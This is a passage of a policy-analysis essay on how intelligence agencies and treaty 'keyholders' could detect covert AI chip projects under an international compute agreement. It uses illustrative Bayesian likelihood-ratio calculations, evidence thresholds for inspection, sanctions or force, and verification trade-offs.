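Larsen writes that many members of the AI 2040 team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". He thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal, and asks whether governments or companies could soon take steps that would make covert projects much less viable.

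The assumption of competent American execution may be the weakest one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop and use their own means of monitoring AI computing power, and that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips, which suggests that neither is being done well yet. The Super Micro case, in which dummy servers passed a government inspection, also suggests that American execution needs to improve. The 80 percent range assumes competence, so less competent searching would move the whole range upward.

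Several critics would rather reduce the number of chips in the world. One proposed destroying much of the existing stock, along with the fabs and the EUV machines, because physical objects are easier to control than research. He gave espionage an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project in such a world, and expected other countries to bomb it. He also doubted that either government would attempt one, because both would be afraid of AI. Another commenter replied that two frightened governments would agree to a lower limit on AI, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

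The AI Futures Project thinks the proposal may be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that hidden chips become more valuable as everyone else's disappear. A covert project with 100,000 chips gains little when its rivals have hundreds of millions, but it could be decisive in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. Being able to detect small covert projects therefore matters most under the strictest agreements. A new fab would also be easiest to recognize under those agreements, because no fabs would be legal.

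### Three signatures and one innocent cause

An agency looking for a covert project will probably have to combine several weak signatures, since it will seldom find a building full of undeclared chips. The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from the supplement.

Analysts start with a 1 in 20 chance that a state is running a covert rebuild, or odds of 1 to 19. They then observe three things: lithography engineers have dropped out of professional networks, front companies are buying parts for chipmaking tools, and a large plant with heavy cooling has appeared on no published plan. Each has an 80 percent chance of appearing if there is a covert rebuild and a 20 percent chance if there isn't. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, the analysts can multiply:

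4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds become 64 : 19, or 77 percent

But an open industrial drive could produce all three. A government that is spending heavily on chips will recruit engineers, buy parts through discreet channels to get around export controls, and let companies put up plants in a hurry. Say that a state with no covert rebuild has a 25 percent chance of being in such a drive. During a drive, each signature appears 65 percent of the time, and otherwise only 5 percent of the time. The average is still 20 percent, so each signature taken alone is exactly as informative as before:

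0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

The difference shows up when all three appear together. In an innocent state, the chance of that is now:

0.25 × 0.65³ + 0.75 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.069

If the three signatures were independent, the probability of seeing all of them without a covert rebuild would be 0.2³, or 0.008. When they are not independent, it is 0.069. A covert rebuild still produces all three with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so the combined likelihood ratio is 0.512 ÷ 0.069, or about 7.4, instead of 64.

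If the analysts already know the drive is under way, each signature is even weaker evidence, worth only 0.8 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.2.

| What the analysts believe | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of a covert rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| The signatures are independent | 64 | 77 percent |
| An open drive might explain all of them | 7.4 | 28 percent |
| An open drive is certainly under way | 1.9 | 9 percent |

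The last row assumes that a drive to replace foreign chips and tools makes a covert rebuild neither more nor less likely. Of the three rows, it is the closest to China's position today, since China is openly pursuing such a drive. An agency that used the first row would make a similar error to the analysts who counted Iraq's aluminum tubes as evidence of centrifuges. A fourth or fifth signature of the same kind would hardly help, because the drive would explain those too.

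Evidence helps when an industrial drive doesn't explain it. Suppose inspectors find an AI chip whose identifier is missing from every declaration. Records contain mistakes, so this wouldn't prove a covert rebuild, but if it is 100 times as likely with a rebuild as without one, it raises the probability of a rebuild from 9 percent to 91 percent. Keyholders would therefore gain more from a precise register of chips and machines than from more reports of hiring and construction.

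### How much proof to ask for

The supplement counts a diversion as successful if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of it. This demanding standard of evidence makes the hideable amount larger than a weaker one would. For example, a state hiding 1 percent of the world's chips might leave plenty of grounds for suspicion but no proof.

A sensible standard depends on what the evidence is for. If wrongly acting against an innocent state costs *F*, and failing to act against a guilty one costs *M*, it is worth acting once the probability of guilt exceeds:

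F ÷ (F + M)

A low probability of a covert project is enough to justify an inspection, because an unnecessary visit is a nuisance but a missed project could be a disaster. An air strike requires a higher probability, because striking an innocent country could start a war. These illustrative thresholds show how much evidence each response would need, given a starting probability of 1 in 20.

| Response | Probability required | Combined likelihood ratio needed |
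|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site | 20 percent | About 5 |
| Impose sanctions | 90 percent | 171 |
| Use force | 99 percent | About 1,900 |

The three signatures would justify an inspection if the rule required only a possibility that a drive was under way, but not if it required certainty. They would never justify sanctions, even if they were independent of one another. An agreement that lets keyholders inspect on suspicion could catch projects that would survive for years under a rule requiring proof first. Keyholders would also have to accept many fruitless inspections, because up to four in five will find nothing if the threshold is a 20 percent probability of a drive.

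One commenter argued that states rarely break arms control agreements openly and more often cheat quietly, keeping each step too small to provoke retaliation. A single demanding standard for responding encourages this kind of cheating, whereas graduated responses to small violations at least bring inspectors closer to finding a large one.

Governments may not respond even to clear evidence. Another critic noted that even if Plan A's verification worked perfectly, leaders could explain the results away, perhaps because admitting the violation would oblige them to do something dangerous. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how they would respond to each finding, but they would find it hard to commit to anything as serious as a military strike, and a cheating state would know that.

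### When inspection reveals too much

More inspection would make the evidence less ambiguous, but states have reasons other than guilt to refuse it. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point using work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In their account, monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both, and the states keep arming even though a deal would leave each better off. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

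AI data centers have the same difficulty, because an inspector who checks what a cluster is doing may also see model weights, military applications or a site layout that would help an enemy bomb it. Under Plan A, both countries deliberately accept the risk of attack. Each country's newest computers are placed where the other can reach them, so that both would lose them if the deal collapsed, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. A government that has agreed to this has less reason to hide where its declared data centers are.

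Engineers are working on ways to protect the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing a tap on every wire that carries data into or out of a data center. Each tap would record a cryptographic hash of the traffic, the same kind of code proposed for fingerprinting TSMC's chip records. An auditor could later select some of the traffic and have the owner send the original data to a special facility, which would check it without exposing it. A separate gateway device would remove hidden signals that the hashes could not catch. The aim is to make it infeasible to secretly send the results of undisclosed work out of the cluster through those wires.

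This could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off inside a declared data center, but an undeclared one has no taps. Inspectors looking for hidden sites have to enter places that the state says contain no AI chips, including bunkers and weapons plants where it has legitimate secrets. An innocent state might therefore refuse too, so a refusal is only modest evidence of cheating. If a guilty state would refuse 95 percent of the time and an innocent one 50 percent, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.9. A refusal would be stronger evidence if inspectors had asked only to measure a base's electricity and cooling water, because an innocent state would have fewer grounds to object.

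Plan A requires companies to publish all their AI research so that no one can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert project can read those papers too. *AI 2040* describes researchers getting close to an AI that learns continually on the job, and acknowledges that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The AI Futures Project replies that secret projects would get the ideas this way but not the chips. It therefore wants the legal projects to advance mostly by adding computing power, and it expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if competitors can copy them.

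A commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had since conceded on a podcast that regulation, more than transparency, would have to slow algorithmic progress. If regulation failed, a fixed stock of hidden chips would become more dangerous every year. Larsen is open to a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead, partly because it would be easier to enforce. Such a limit would also make a covert rebuild easier to find, because governments would have fewer legal purchases and construction projects to sort through.

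### After a state has seized the chips

All of this assumes the suspect still appears to be complying. A state might instead take over the governed chips on its territory, expel the inspectors and start racing. The remaining keyholders would then want to know whether it also had hidden chips to fall back on.

A seizure of locked chips would give the keyholders good reason to suspect a covert rebuild, because seizing them makes more sense for a government that has replacements on the way. The keyholders might therefore put the initial chance of a rebuild at 50 percent instead of 5 percent. In the earlier example, where an open industrial drive was certainly under way, the same three signatures would then imply a 65 percent chance of a covert rebuild instead of 9 percent.

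The keyholders would have less time to gather evidence. Suppose new evidence doubles the odds of a secret rebuild every three months. The keyholders would need about 22 months to reach 90 percent confidence if they started at 1 in 20, but between 9 and 10 months if they started at 50 percent. Starting at 50 percent would save them a little over a year, so they would be worse off if racing finished the rebuild more than that much sooner.

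Evidence might also arrive more slowly. The keyholders would have lost their inspectors and the state's declarations, which had provided the most revealing discrepancies. The state would probably be expanding its fabs and data centers openly by then, so each sign of a hidden project would be even easier to explain innocently. Some sources could improve, though. Engineers who had accepted a secret program might object to an open confrontation, and governments that had kept intelligence to themselves would have less reason to withhold it.

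The search for hidden chips is more urgent if the locks on the known chips hold. Larsen cites a criticism by Tom Davidson that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", a huge stock of computers that a government could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the rules broke down. If a state seized 20 million H100-equivalents and could run them freely, another 500,000 hidden under a dam would add only 2.5 percent. The keyholders should then worry about the chips they can already locate. But if the seized chips stopped working at their next update, within three months in the flexHEG design, the state would have only the hidden ones left. The keyholders would need to find those before the fabs could add to them.
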